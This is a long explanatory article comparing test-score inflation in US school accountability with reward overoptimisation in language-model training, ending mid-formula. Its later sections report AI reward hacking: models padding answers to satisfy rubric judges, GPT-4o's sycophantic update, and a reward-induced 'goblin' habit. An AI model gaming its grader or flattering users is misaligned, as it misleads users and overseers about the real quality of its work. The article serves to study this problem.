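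*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that state trends were significantly more positive than NAEP trends, by an average of 0.08 standard deviations over two years. It put the figure for 2009 to 2024 at about 0.05. On Ho's measure, an excess of 0.08 with no real change would make *P* about 52%. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) found an average excess of the same size in four states in the 1990s. Kentucky's reading scores moved away from NAEP more than nine times as fast. Inflation seems to be widespread, but Kentucky's was unusually large.

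### Which questions improved in Chicago

Chicago's policy put pressure on pupils as well as schools. From 1996–97, pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils met the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs.

In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2002), the economist Brian Jacob used records that followed individual pupils from year to year. He used the data from several years before the policy to predict how later pupils would have scored without it. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.2 in reading. Scores in other Midwestern cities, such as St. Louis and Milwaukee, stayed roughly flat over the same period, so the policy probably caused Chicago's rise.

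Chicago pupils also took a state test that played no part in the new policy. Their scores on it had been catching up with those of other Illinois cities since before 1996, and the gap did not close any faster when the policy began. The published version of the study, *Accountability, incentives and behavior* (Jacob, 2005), limits this finding to younger pupils.

The state test was an imperfect audit measure. Before 1996 it arguably mattered more than the Iowa test, because newspapers printed its results every year. When attention moved to the Iowa test, teachers may have stopped preparing pupils for the state test, and any inflation in its scores would have started to fade. Jacob acknowledges in Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* that the comparison can't show how much of the gain was real.

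Jacob's analysis of individual questions is more informative. It compares pupils who took the same form of the Iowa test before and after the policy. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on computation and basic number questions, and by 1.7 points on questions that required estimation, data interpretation or problem-solving. The Iowa test puts more emphasis on computation than the state test does. Pupils made real progress on every broad group of questions, but most of it was on the skills that earned the most marks, which is the pattern reallocation should produce.

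### Effort, cheating and content

Critics have offered three other explanations for the gap between high-stakes tests and audits, and each fits some of the studies better than others.

Lack of effort on tests with no consequences can hardly explain the gap of six or seven months on the other tests in the 1991 experiment. A few weeks after the district's own test, about 135 pupils took a parallel form of it, with different questions written to the same design. Nothing depended on the result, yet median scores were within one month, or two percentile points, of those on the real test. Klein and colleagues argue that even if pupils don't try very hard on NAEP, their gains on it are still accurate as long as they make the same effort every time.

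Greater effort contributed to the gains in Chicago. Scores on the reading test rose by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and by 6.7 points on the last fifth, which suggests that pupils kept concentrating for longer. They also left fewer questions blank, but Jacob calculates that random guessing could account for at most 10 to 15% of the overall gains. A pupil who tries harder on the day gets a higher score without reading any better, so this is still inflation. The estimate is wrong only if pupils also began to try less on the state test, which Jacob thinks may have happened.

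The second explanation is cheating. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, argues that lax test security causes inflation, whatever the stakes. The title refers to a 1987 finding by John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor, that every US state was reporting elementary test scores above the national average. Schools bought these tests off the shelf and ran them with no outside supervision. Staff could read the questions in advance, allow extra time or reuse the same form for years. Phelps reanalysed Cannell's data and found no link between high stakes and inflation. States with weak results overall had the most inflation, whether or not they had high-stakes testing.

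Part of this dispute is about what "high-stakes" means. Phelps counts a test as high-stakes only if laws or regulations attach consequences to the scores, and by that standard all but one of Cannell's tests were low-stakes. The test in the 1991 experiment was also low-stakes if only tangible sanctions count. Koretz counts any test on which teachers feel strong pressure. Phelps's own account of superintendents who wanted good press fits that definition, so Cannell's data show that scores can become inflated without formal penalties, but not that pressure is harmless.

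Phelps also objects, fairly, that nobody can check a study of an unnamed district and unnamed tests. The parallel form is again the best evidence on cheating. If teachers had leaked questions or allowed extra time on the district's test, pupils should have done noticeably worse on a fresh version given by outsiders. They did not, although the sample was small and practice on the first test may have hidden a small difference. In Chicago, Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt found that cheating rose substantially under the new policy but explained only a tiny part of the gains. Cheating remains a more plausible explanation in Texas, where teachers gave the state test to their own pupils and there were documented cases.

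The third explanation is that two tests with the same name can cover different things. Kentucky is the best evidence against this, because the state legislature required its test to reflect the frameworks that define what NAEP covers. Texas instead based its test on its own curriculum. Klein and colleagues ask rhetorically how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country, but their question doesn't measure that difference.

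Jacob's 2007 study used results for individual questions on NAEP and the state test to examine why gains on the two tests differed. NAEP's open-ended questions and its use of calculators and rulers did not explain the difference. Adjusting more fully for skills and question formats explained it in the fourth grade, but not in the eighth.

Even in the fourth grade, that doesn't rule out score inflation on the Texas test, since a gain mainly in the skills it emphasised would still overstate progress in reading and mathematics in general. But Ho warns against treating one of two conflicting trends as the true one. Choosing an audit measure partly means deciding what to measure, and data on the tests themselves can't settle that.

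### Real gains

Some of the rise in scores reflected learning. Fourth-graders in Texas gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations in mathematics on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than pupils in the rest of the country. Chicago's scores on the state test kept rising under the new policy, so there was no obvious loss of other skills. The city's weakest schools improved at problem-solving and data analysis as well as computation, while the stronger schools improved little if at all in those areas. Jacob also argues that a gain can be worth having even if it doesn't carry over to other tests, as when a child learns to add fractions.

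The best evidence comes from No Child Left Behind, the 2002 law that made every state test its pupils and act against schools that fell short. In a 2011 study, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states that already had similar systems, where the law changed less, with states that did not. They measured the effect on NAEP, so inflation of the state tests cannot explain their result. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations. For comparison, Klein and colleagues put the effect of small classes on third-grade reading in Tennessee at about 0.25. Eighth-grade mathematics improved too, mainly among weaker pupils, but Dee and Jacob found no gain in fourth-grade reading. Their estimates assume that scores in both groups of states would otherwise have followed their earlier trends.

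Pressure does not reliably produce gains like these. *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an incentive programme for teachers that had reached more than 180 US schools by 2007. One evaluation found no significant effect even on the high-stakes tests. Another, which used a low-stakes mathematics test, found small gains in the younger grades and none or slight losses in the older ones, averaging 0.01 standard deviations. A Texas scheme did better. It paid high-school teachers $500 to $1,000 for each pupil who scored at least 3 out of 5 on an Advanced Placement exam, a test of college-level work, and paid the pupils a smaller sum.

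If accountability raised real learning, easing it might lower learning. US scores in mathematics and reading fell steadily from 2013, after two decades of progress (Donald, 2026, *U.S. student achievement was falling long before pandemic, study finds*). States were retreating from the federal accountability law's penalties around then, and Congress replaced the law in 2015. The Harvard economist Thomas Kane, quoted in *Kids' test scores began declining way before COVID* (2026), says school districts learned that "nobody was looking over their shoulders". But Kane's research group does not draw a direct causal link between the retreat and the decline, and teenagers' use of social media also began to grow rapidly around 2013.

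## Score inflation in models trained on learned rewards

Researchers who study school tests have to find a second test and hope that it measures the right thing. Researchers who study language models can choose the target themselves, train a grader to imitate it, and track the scores from both while another model trains on the grader's scores. By 2022, AI researchers had often seen a model's answers get worse as its reward went up, but few had measured the effect carefully because doing so requires many expensive human judgements.

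### A reward model in place of people

To avoid the expense of human judgments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a model instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, as true quality. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those choices, as ordinary reward models learn from people's. The researchers then optimized a language model to raise its score from one of the smaller models. The gold model scored the same answers, but those scores were not used in the optimization, so they served as the audit measure.

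Gao and colleagues optimised against the small reward model in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling. Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes *n* answers, and the researchers keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. With both methods, the gold score generally rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Optimising a learned score past the point where real quality starts to fall is called overoptimisation.

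One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a remark about tornadoes highest, and the gold score dropped from 0.48 to −0.34. Single questions don't follow the average curve closely, though. Out of 30,000 answers, the small model scored a sentence about potholes highest, and the gold model gave it 0.55, slightly more than it gave the sponge. By the experiment's definition, the pothole sentence is the better answer, which shows how much the experiment assumes by treating the gold model's scores as correct.

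### Where the peak lies

To measure how far the answers had moved, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence from the starting model. The results fitted simple formulas once they took the square root of this number, *d*. With the starting model's gold score set to zero, the gold score was

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, *a* is the rate of early improvement and *b* is how fast the improvement wears off.

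The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-*n* the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak and its height are

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b} \qquad\qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

The whole gain has gone at *a*/*b*, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning the slope is *a* − *b* − *b* log *d*, which gives

$$d^* = e^{a/b-1} \qquad\qquad R^* = b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

Here the gain has gone at *e* to the power *a*/*b*, about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

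As an invented example, suppose that *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.2 for a model trained by reinforcement learning. The gold score then peaks at *d* = *e*², or about 7.4, roughly 1.5 standard deviations above the starting model's score. The gain shrinks to 0.9 by *d* = 15 and disappears by about *d* = 20. Training beyond that point leaves the model worse than it was at the start. The small reward model's score rises throughout, so an engineer who sees only that score has no reason to stop training.

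For best-of-*n*, the distance depends only on the number of answers, since the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With the same two constants, the peak is at *d* = 1.5, or the best of about 25 answers. Keeping the best of about 22,000 would be no better than taking the first one. The distances for the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small model's score, the two methods looked much more alike.

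Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, so a good fit to the original data is weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep gain. They found no satisfactory formula for the small model's own score.

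Regressional effects can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the errors in the small reward model's scores followed a bell curve, the gold score would rise more slowly than the small model's, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects, which occur as the answers become unlike those the reward model learned from. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it separately.

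### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. For reinforcement learning, *a* stayed about the same at every size and *b* fell as the reward model grew. Because the peak's position depends exponentially on *a*/*b*, a modest drop in *b* moves the peak much further out. In the example, lowering *b* from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 7.4 to about 20 and doubles its height from 1.5 to 3.

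More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

The size of the learner made little difference. A learner with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its two scores was almost the same, although a more capable model might be expected to find a reward model's faults sooner. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they expected none of their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating a grader. Both models are very small by current standards, so this result is weak evidence about today's learners.

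Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. At any given KL distance, the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Lambert says a heavier penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings, which may explain the disagreement.

A bigger worry is that the gold model and its imitators were all built on the same family of language models and may share blind spots. An experiment by Bai and colleagues from the same year, described by Lambert, partly addresses this. They split a preference dataset in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. A language model trained against one reward model at first scored higher on both, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. Neither reward model had learned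 from the other's choices, so scores can diverge even when no reward model imitates a gold model.

### AI judges with rubrics

A rubric might help, because it tells the judge what to look for. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a remedy that leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. Its runs without the remedy are a good test of ordinary rubric training. Yang and colleagues trained open Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the trained model's answers to separate benchmark questions. The stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much per word, so Yang and colleagues, like most people who train models this way, didn't use it for training.

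On medical questions, both judges' scores for the largest learner rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the stronger judge's score had fallen to about 28%, while the training judge's score had risen to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%. Smaller learners showed the same pattern. The table gives the stronger judge's scores, in percent.

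| Learner | Medical, peak | Medical, average of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The medical result for the largest learner is less certain than it looks. The peak is the highest of about 30 measurements, so chance probably raises it a little. Yang and colleagues also ran nearly every setting only once. They repeated just two, both with versions of their remedy and a smaller learner. The two runs' averages differed by less than a point in one setting and by about three points in the other, which is as large as the decline itself. The science results are far too large to be explained by a lucky peak or by variation between runs.

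The training judge's score rose even on questions that the learner had never trained on. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. Lambert's distinction fits this case because the learner had got better at what the judge rewards, but the judge's rewards no longer matched the quality of the answers.

A constant bias in either judge can't produce the divergence. If the training judge always added 30 points to an answer's true quality and the stronger judge always took off 5, their scores would rise and fall together, 35 points apart. In the medical run, however, the gap widened from 29 points to 44. A training judge that exaggerated every improvement by half could widen the gap, but its curve would still turn down when the stronger judge's did.

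Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out that the stronger judge's errors change as the learner changes. If that judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked long, heavily formatted answers too harshly, and the learner wrote more of them, its score would fall even if the quality stayed the same. When they looked at the answers from late in training, they found largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to the science questions ran to the maximum length. Low marks for such answers are hard to attribute to bias. The disagreements were also almost entirely in one direction. At step 600, the training judge gave credit where the stronger judge did not on 43% of the science criteria, and the reverse happened on 0.1%.

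*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the divergence by adding known biases to a judge, so a biased training judge is enough to cause it.

### A better training judge

GPT-4o-mini is a poor judge by 2026 standards, and a better one might solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests this with four main training runs of the same 7-billion-parameter learner, two on medical questions and two on science. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as its judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model. A panel of three leading models from different companies, none of them used in training, marked the answers against the same rubrics. On the learner's original answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini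 agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

The paper's main measure is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it at one check but did not credit it 25 steps earlier. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. By the end of training, according to the panel, most of what the learner was being rewarded for adding was not there. Learners with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise on medical questions, which fits the earlier finding that the learner's size matters little.

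With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend, which is a large improvement. These figures are also conservative because all three panel members had to reject a criterion.

Quality did not always collapse when credit was inflated. On HealthBench, the set of medical conversations with physicians' rubrics, the learner trained with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200 and ended at 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the stronger judge, it peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. On science questions with the weaker judge, the panel's score barely fell after its peak, whereas Yang and colleagues found a 22-point drop with the same judge. This difference may be partly because they used a separate benchmark with its own rubrics.

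### When the rubric is the problem

A judge that applies a rubric perfectly still measures only what is in the rubric. The same paper therefore compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the stronger judge, and had the same panel of three judges mark the answers with and without the rubrics. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on about 86% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on about 80% when it didn't.

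Ratings on a seven-point scale, given without the rubrics, show what had changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weights suggest why. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or advice to see a doctor, and less than 9% to things it should avoid, such as false statements. It is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the learner met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%, which is reallocation in Koretz's terms. The answers also became nearly three times as long, so they made more claims, and some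 of the extra claims were wrong.

This is the closest result here to the strong version of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure does harm, because the model ends up worse than it started. But the audit also favors some qualities over others. Its instructions for grading without a rubric told the judges to rate conciseness separately, pay special attention to factual errors, and mark a long answer with several mistakes below a short accurate one. A patient who wanted every possibility covered might weigh these things differently. On HealthBench questions, the same comparison showed a much smaller drop in overall quality, from 4.64 to 4.41. Quality probably did fall, but how much depends a good deal on the reader.

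### Cases from OpenAI's products

Those experiments used small learners and, mostly, weak graders. OpenAI has described two cases in which reward signals changed its products in ways it didn't intend.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one example from Lambert, it congratulated a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change it caused.

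The new model did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the ones the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small group of users, who liked it. User ratings were part of the reward, so this test weighted qualities in much the same way as the grader, and such a test can't reveal inflation however many people take part. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days.

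In a second, better-documented case, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff examined, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins.

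The reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins, although goblins were not part of what it was meant to measure, much as an essay grader might favor essays that open with a quotation. The habit also spread to answers where the reward had never applied. During training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, and some of the model's own answers containing goblins then turned up in the training data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. The company could trace this habit because a rare word is easy to count. A slight tendency to sound more certain than the evidence allows would matter more and be much harder to spot.

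Neither case requires the model to represent its grader and aim to please it. OpenAI has also described a test for that more worrying possibility. Researchers train a model to believe that its grader rewards one thing while its user or OpenAI's leadership wants another, and see which it follows. The test needs this conflict because a model that had learned only what its grader likes might take that as a clue to what the user wants, and follow it for the user's sake.

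### Gold judges are models too

In nearly all these experiments, the "gold" judge used to measure true quality is itself a model. Gao and colleagues used a reward model, and Yang and colleagues used a single AI judge. Even the HealthBench scores come from a language model, which decided whether each answer met rubrics written by physicians. If the gold judge shares a weakness with the training judge, a learner that exploits it will raise both scores, and the experiment will understate the inflation. The experiment will overstate the inflation if the gold judge is biased against the learner's new style.

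Only the paper with the three-model panel compares its judges with human experts. On about 3,200 marking decisions in each subject, panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, on a measure that counts passes and fails equally. GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. The panel is better, but by less than the labels "gold" and "weak" imply. The answers in this check came from GPT-4 models, not from models trained on an AI judge, so the check doesn't show whether the judges would agree with experts as often after such training.

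Replacing the gold judge with people would help only if they had the time and knowledge to check an answer. Users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o, for example, liked it. A convincing test would have experts grade answers from before and after a peak without knowing which were which. None of the three rubric and reward-model experiments did that.

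## How teaching to the grader narrows what is learned

Whoever concentrates on what a grader rewards has less time, or less room in an answer, for everything else. This narrowing is a loss of breadth in what learners study or produce. People use the word in three ways. A school narrows *between subjects* when it cuts history to make room for English. An English teacher narrows *within a subject* when she drops sources and objections to concentrate on structure and grammar. A school narrows *among learners* when it gives extra help to the pupils who matter most to its rating and less to the rest.

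Of the three kinds of narrowing, only narrowing within a subject inflates that subject's score. Cutting history to make time for English leaves the English score accurate, because nobody uses that score to judge how well pupils know history. Giving some pupils extra help also leaves each pupil's score accurate, although a summary of the scores can exaggerate the improvement. If ten pupils in a hundred gain five points each and cross the pass mark, the pass rate rises by ten percentage points and the average score by half a point. Both practices still harm the pupils who miss out on history or on help, and an audit of the English score won't detect that harm.

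### Teaching time

No Child Left Behind penalized schools for poor results in reading and mathematics. The Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) reports a nationally representative survey of 349 school districts, five years after the law. In elementary schools, 62% of districts had added time for English or mathematics, and 44% had done so while cutting time for something else. Districts that increased English time did so by an average of 141 minutes a week.

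| Subject or period | Districts that cut it | Average cut in those districts (minutes a week) | Average over all districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social studies | 36% | 76 | 27 |
| Science | 28% | 75 | 21 |
| Recess | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Art and music | 16% | 57 | 9 |
| Physical education | 9% | 40 | 4 |

The last column multiplies the other two, assuming that the remaining districts changed nothing. Berliner (2011), in *Rational responses to high stakes testing*, treats the larger figures as national averages and says that social studies lost over an hour a week. The national average was probably nearer half an hour. In the districts that made cuts, though, social studies lost about a third of its time.

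The US Department of Education replied to such findings that schools were adding teaching time, not taking it from other subjects. Its press secretary cited a federal survey in which teaching time in the first four grades grew by two hours a week over 15 years, according to Education Week's *The Ed. Department's Read on Curriculum Research* (2007). But English and mathematics accounted for that growth, while science and social studies lost time. Most of those years also came before the law, so the law can't have started the shift. Better evidence that tests change what is taught comes from states that tested different subjects in different years. An article from ASCD, a US educators' association, notes that teachers there emphasised whichever subjects were due to be tested that year. It is hard to think of another cause that would follow the same timetable.

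Berliner also argues that poor children lose the most. In California, 45% of pupils in schools serving wealthy families had music lessons, compared with 25% in schools serving poor families. Berliner blames the gap on test pressure, but wealthier schools may well have taught more music before the tests mattered.

### Lessons in test-sized pieces

*High-Stakes Testing and Curricular Control* (Au, 2007) combined 49 qualitative studies of American classrooms, mostly based on interviews and observation, to examine how high-stakes tests changed teaching. Some studies found changes in both directions.

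| What changed | Usual direction | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Narrower: 69% of studies | Broader: 29% |
| Form of knowledge | Fragmented: 49% | Integrated: 20% |
| Teaching | More teacher-centred: 65% | More student-centred: 12% |

Fragmented knowledge is knowledge of isolated facts and procedures in the form the test uses. One Massachusetts teacher said about writing lessons, "We're teaching them how to follow a format," and compared the result to painting by numbers.

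These percentages are shares of studies, not of classrooms. Researchers are more likely to write about a change than about its absence, as Au acknowledges, and only two of the 49 studies reported no change. The 69% also combines cuts to untested subjects with cuts inside tested ones, so it doesn't show how common the score-inflating kind is. Most of the "broader" content behind the 29% was material that a test required. For example, social studies lessons included writing practice in a state that tested writing but not social studies, which might also count as narrowing social studies.

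Of the 28 studies that found changes in all three areas, 21 reported the usual direction in each, and six reported the opposite in each. The opposite pattern occurred mainly where teachers were preparing pupils for more demanding tasks. New York's history exam includes an essay based on documents, so teachers had a reason to teach pupils how to use them. Another study compared writing tests in five states and found that poorly designed ones encouraged a mechanical five-paragraph essay. These findings are what the weights in Koretz and colleagues' framework would predict, because teachers have less reason to drop a skill that counts in the score.

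### Pupils near the pass mark

When a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, a pupil's improvement counts only if it turns a fail into a pass. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied Chicago after the city's own reforms of 1996 and again after No Child Left Behind. Both times, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. The pass mark varied in difficulty by grade and year, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention to pupils near whichever mark applied.

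In a presentation of their work, Neal and Schanzenbach quote a teacher from press coverage: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The teacher was also told to cross off those who would pass anyway, and to work with whoever was left. One anecdote can't show how common the practice was. The test scores are better evidence, though lessons that happened to suit average pupils could have produced some of the same pattern.

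### Which qualities a model neglects

Language models trained on rubrics also seem to do worst on the parts that are hardest to fake. Yang and colleagues, who used a stronger judge to show that quality fell in rubric-trained models, broke down the results at step 600 by type of criterion. They compared ordinary training with a run that randomly left out about half of each rubric at every step. The training judge passed almost the same share of criteria in both runs, but the stronger judge did not. The table gives the percentage of criteria the stronger judge passed for the 8-billion-parameter learner.

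| Type of criterion | Ordinary training | Half the rubric left out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science: comparisons | 41.9 | 55.9 | 14.0 |
| Science: limitations | 52.4 | 64.8 | 12.4 |
| Science: impact | 48.9 | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| Science: examples | 59.5 | 63.4 | 3.9 |
| Medicine: awareness of context | 31.3 | 44.0 | 12.7 |
| Medicine: all clinical criteria | 50.2 | 54.1 | 3.9 |
| Medicine: communication | 35.4 | 35.9 | 0.5 |

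Ordinary training fell furthest behind on criteria that require thought about the particular question, such as how two methods differ or what this patient has already said. A template can supply an example or a tidy layout, but it helps little with these criteria. In the essay example, a model would keep writing neat paragraphs but stop answering objections.

The table compares two runs rather than one model before and after training, so it shows losses only indirectly. It may understate them, because quality also fell in the run with the partial rubric, though by less. The pattern is much less clear for the learner with 4 billion parameters. In its better science run with a partial rubric, the advantage was 6.1 points on examples and 6.4 on comparisons, but it did worse than ordinary training on limitations. The result for the larger model is only suggestive, because there was one run per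 setting.

### Answers that grow alike

A model can also narrow by giving much the same answer every time. A grader that scores one answer at a time does not reward variety, because variety is a property of a set of answers. If one kind of answer always scores best, the model gets the highest score by always giving that kind.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early, careful test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitating examples and then by reinforcement learning on a reward model. After each stage, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After reinforcement learning, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, and even summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. A third measure, which counts contradictions between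 summaries, hardly changed. Initial tests on general instructions also found no meaningful difference, perhaps because the measures work best on short texts.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured changes in output diversity in a more recent model, Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the average distance between answers. The table shows how each stage changed that distance, as a percentage of its value before post-training.

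| Version | Imitating example answers | Training on preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

Another measure estimates how many of the 16 answers are really different. Its average fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, and from 6.9 to 2.6 for short stories. The Think version used a wider vocabulary in its stories than the original model did, so the stories were alike in content.

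Most of the loss of variety came before the learned graders were used, when the model copied answers written by other models. The Think version copied only two models. Imitation doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can leave a model either less or more varied than the examples. Specific examples can also matter a lot. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern in one open model's fiction, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its training data.

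In Olmo 3, the stage closest to a learned grader is the training on preference pairs, which shifts the model towards the preferred answer in each pair without a separate reward model. This stage removed 23 points of variety from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had less variety left by then. The reinforcement learning mostly used rewards that a program can check. The version trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all its variety but learned less, solving 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 93% for Think.

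In training with an AI judge, Yang and colleagues tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Late in the science runs, entropy averaged 0.295 with the full rubric and 0.347 with a random part of it left out.

### Why typical answers win

Raters may be part of the cause. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people prefer familiar text, so a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will still favour the typical answer. They used a model trained only to predict text to measure the probability of each answer in 6,874 pairs that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful.

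Zhang and colleagues then work out what this does in training. Let α be the strength of the taste for typical text, β the weight of the KL penalty, and π<sub>ref</sub> the probability that the starting model gives an answer. The model that best balances reward against penalty gives each answer a probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

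Suppose an essay has three equally good openings, which the starting model uses 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3, and training changes the shares to 78%, 17% and 5%. The change isn't due to true quality, which is the same for all three.

One weakness of the evidence is that equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Typical text is often clearer, and a rater who prefers clear text isn't biased. Some of the measured preference for typical text may therefore be reasonable.

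*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes the loss to the KL penalty instead. It proves that when groups of people disagree, a model trained in the usual way gives the majority's favourite far more often than its share of support warrants. The same formula produces this effect even with α at zero. If 60% of readers prefer essay A to essay B, the Bradley-Terry model scores A 0.41 higher than B. With β at 0.1 and both essays equally likely before training, the trained model writes A 98% of the time. It would match the readers' 60% only if β were 1.

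When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, summaries of the same post became even more alike. On either account, a heavier penalty should have preserved variety, because a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The formula describes the result of perfect training, which real training may not reach, so neither account is complete.

The lost variety can sometimes be recovered. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking a model for five answers with their probabilities, instead of just one, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that no change made when the model is answering can solve the problem alone, but the only such change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning.

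### Borderline prompts

Chicago's borderline pupils have a partial counterpart in AI training, because a group of answers with identical scores produces no update. With a pass-or-fail grader and 16 answers, each with a probability *p* of passing, the chance of identical scores is

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

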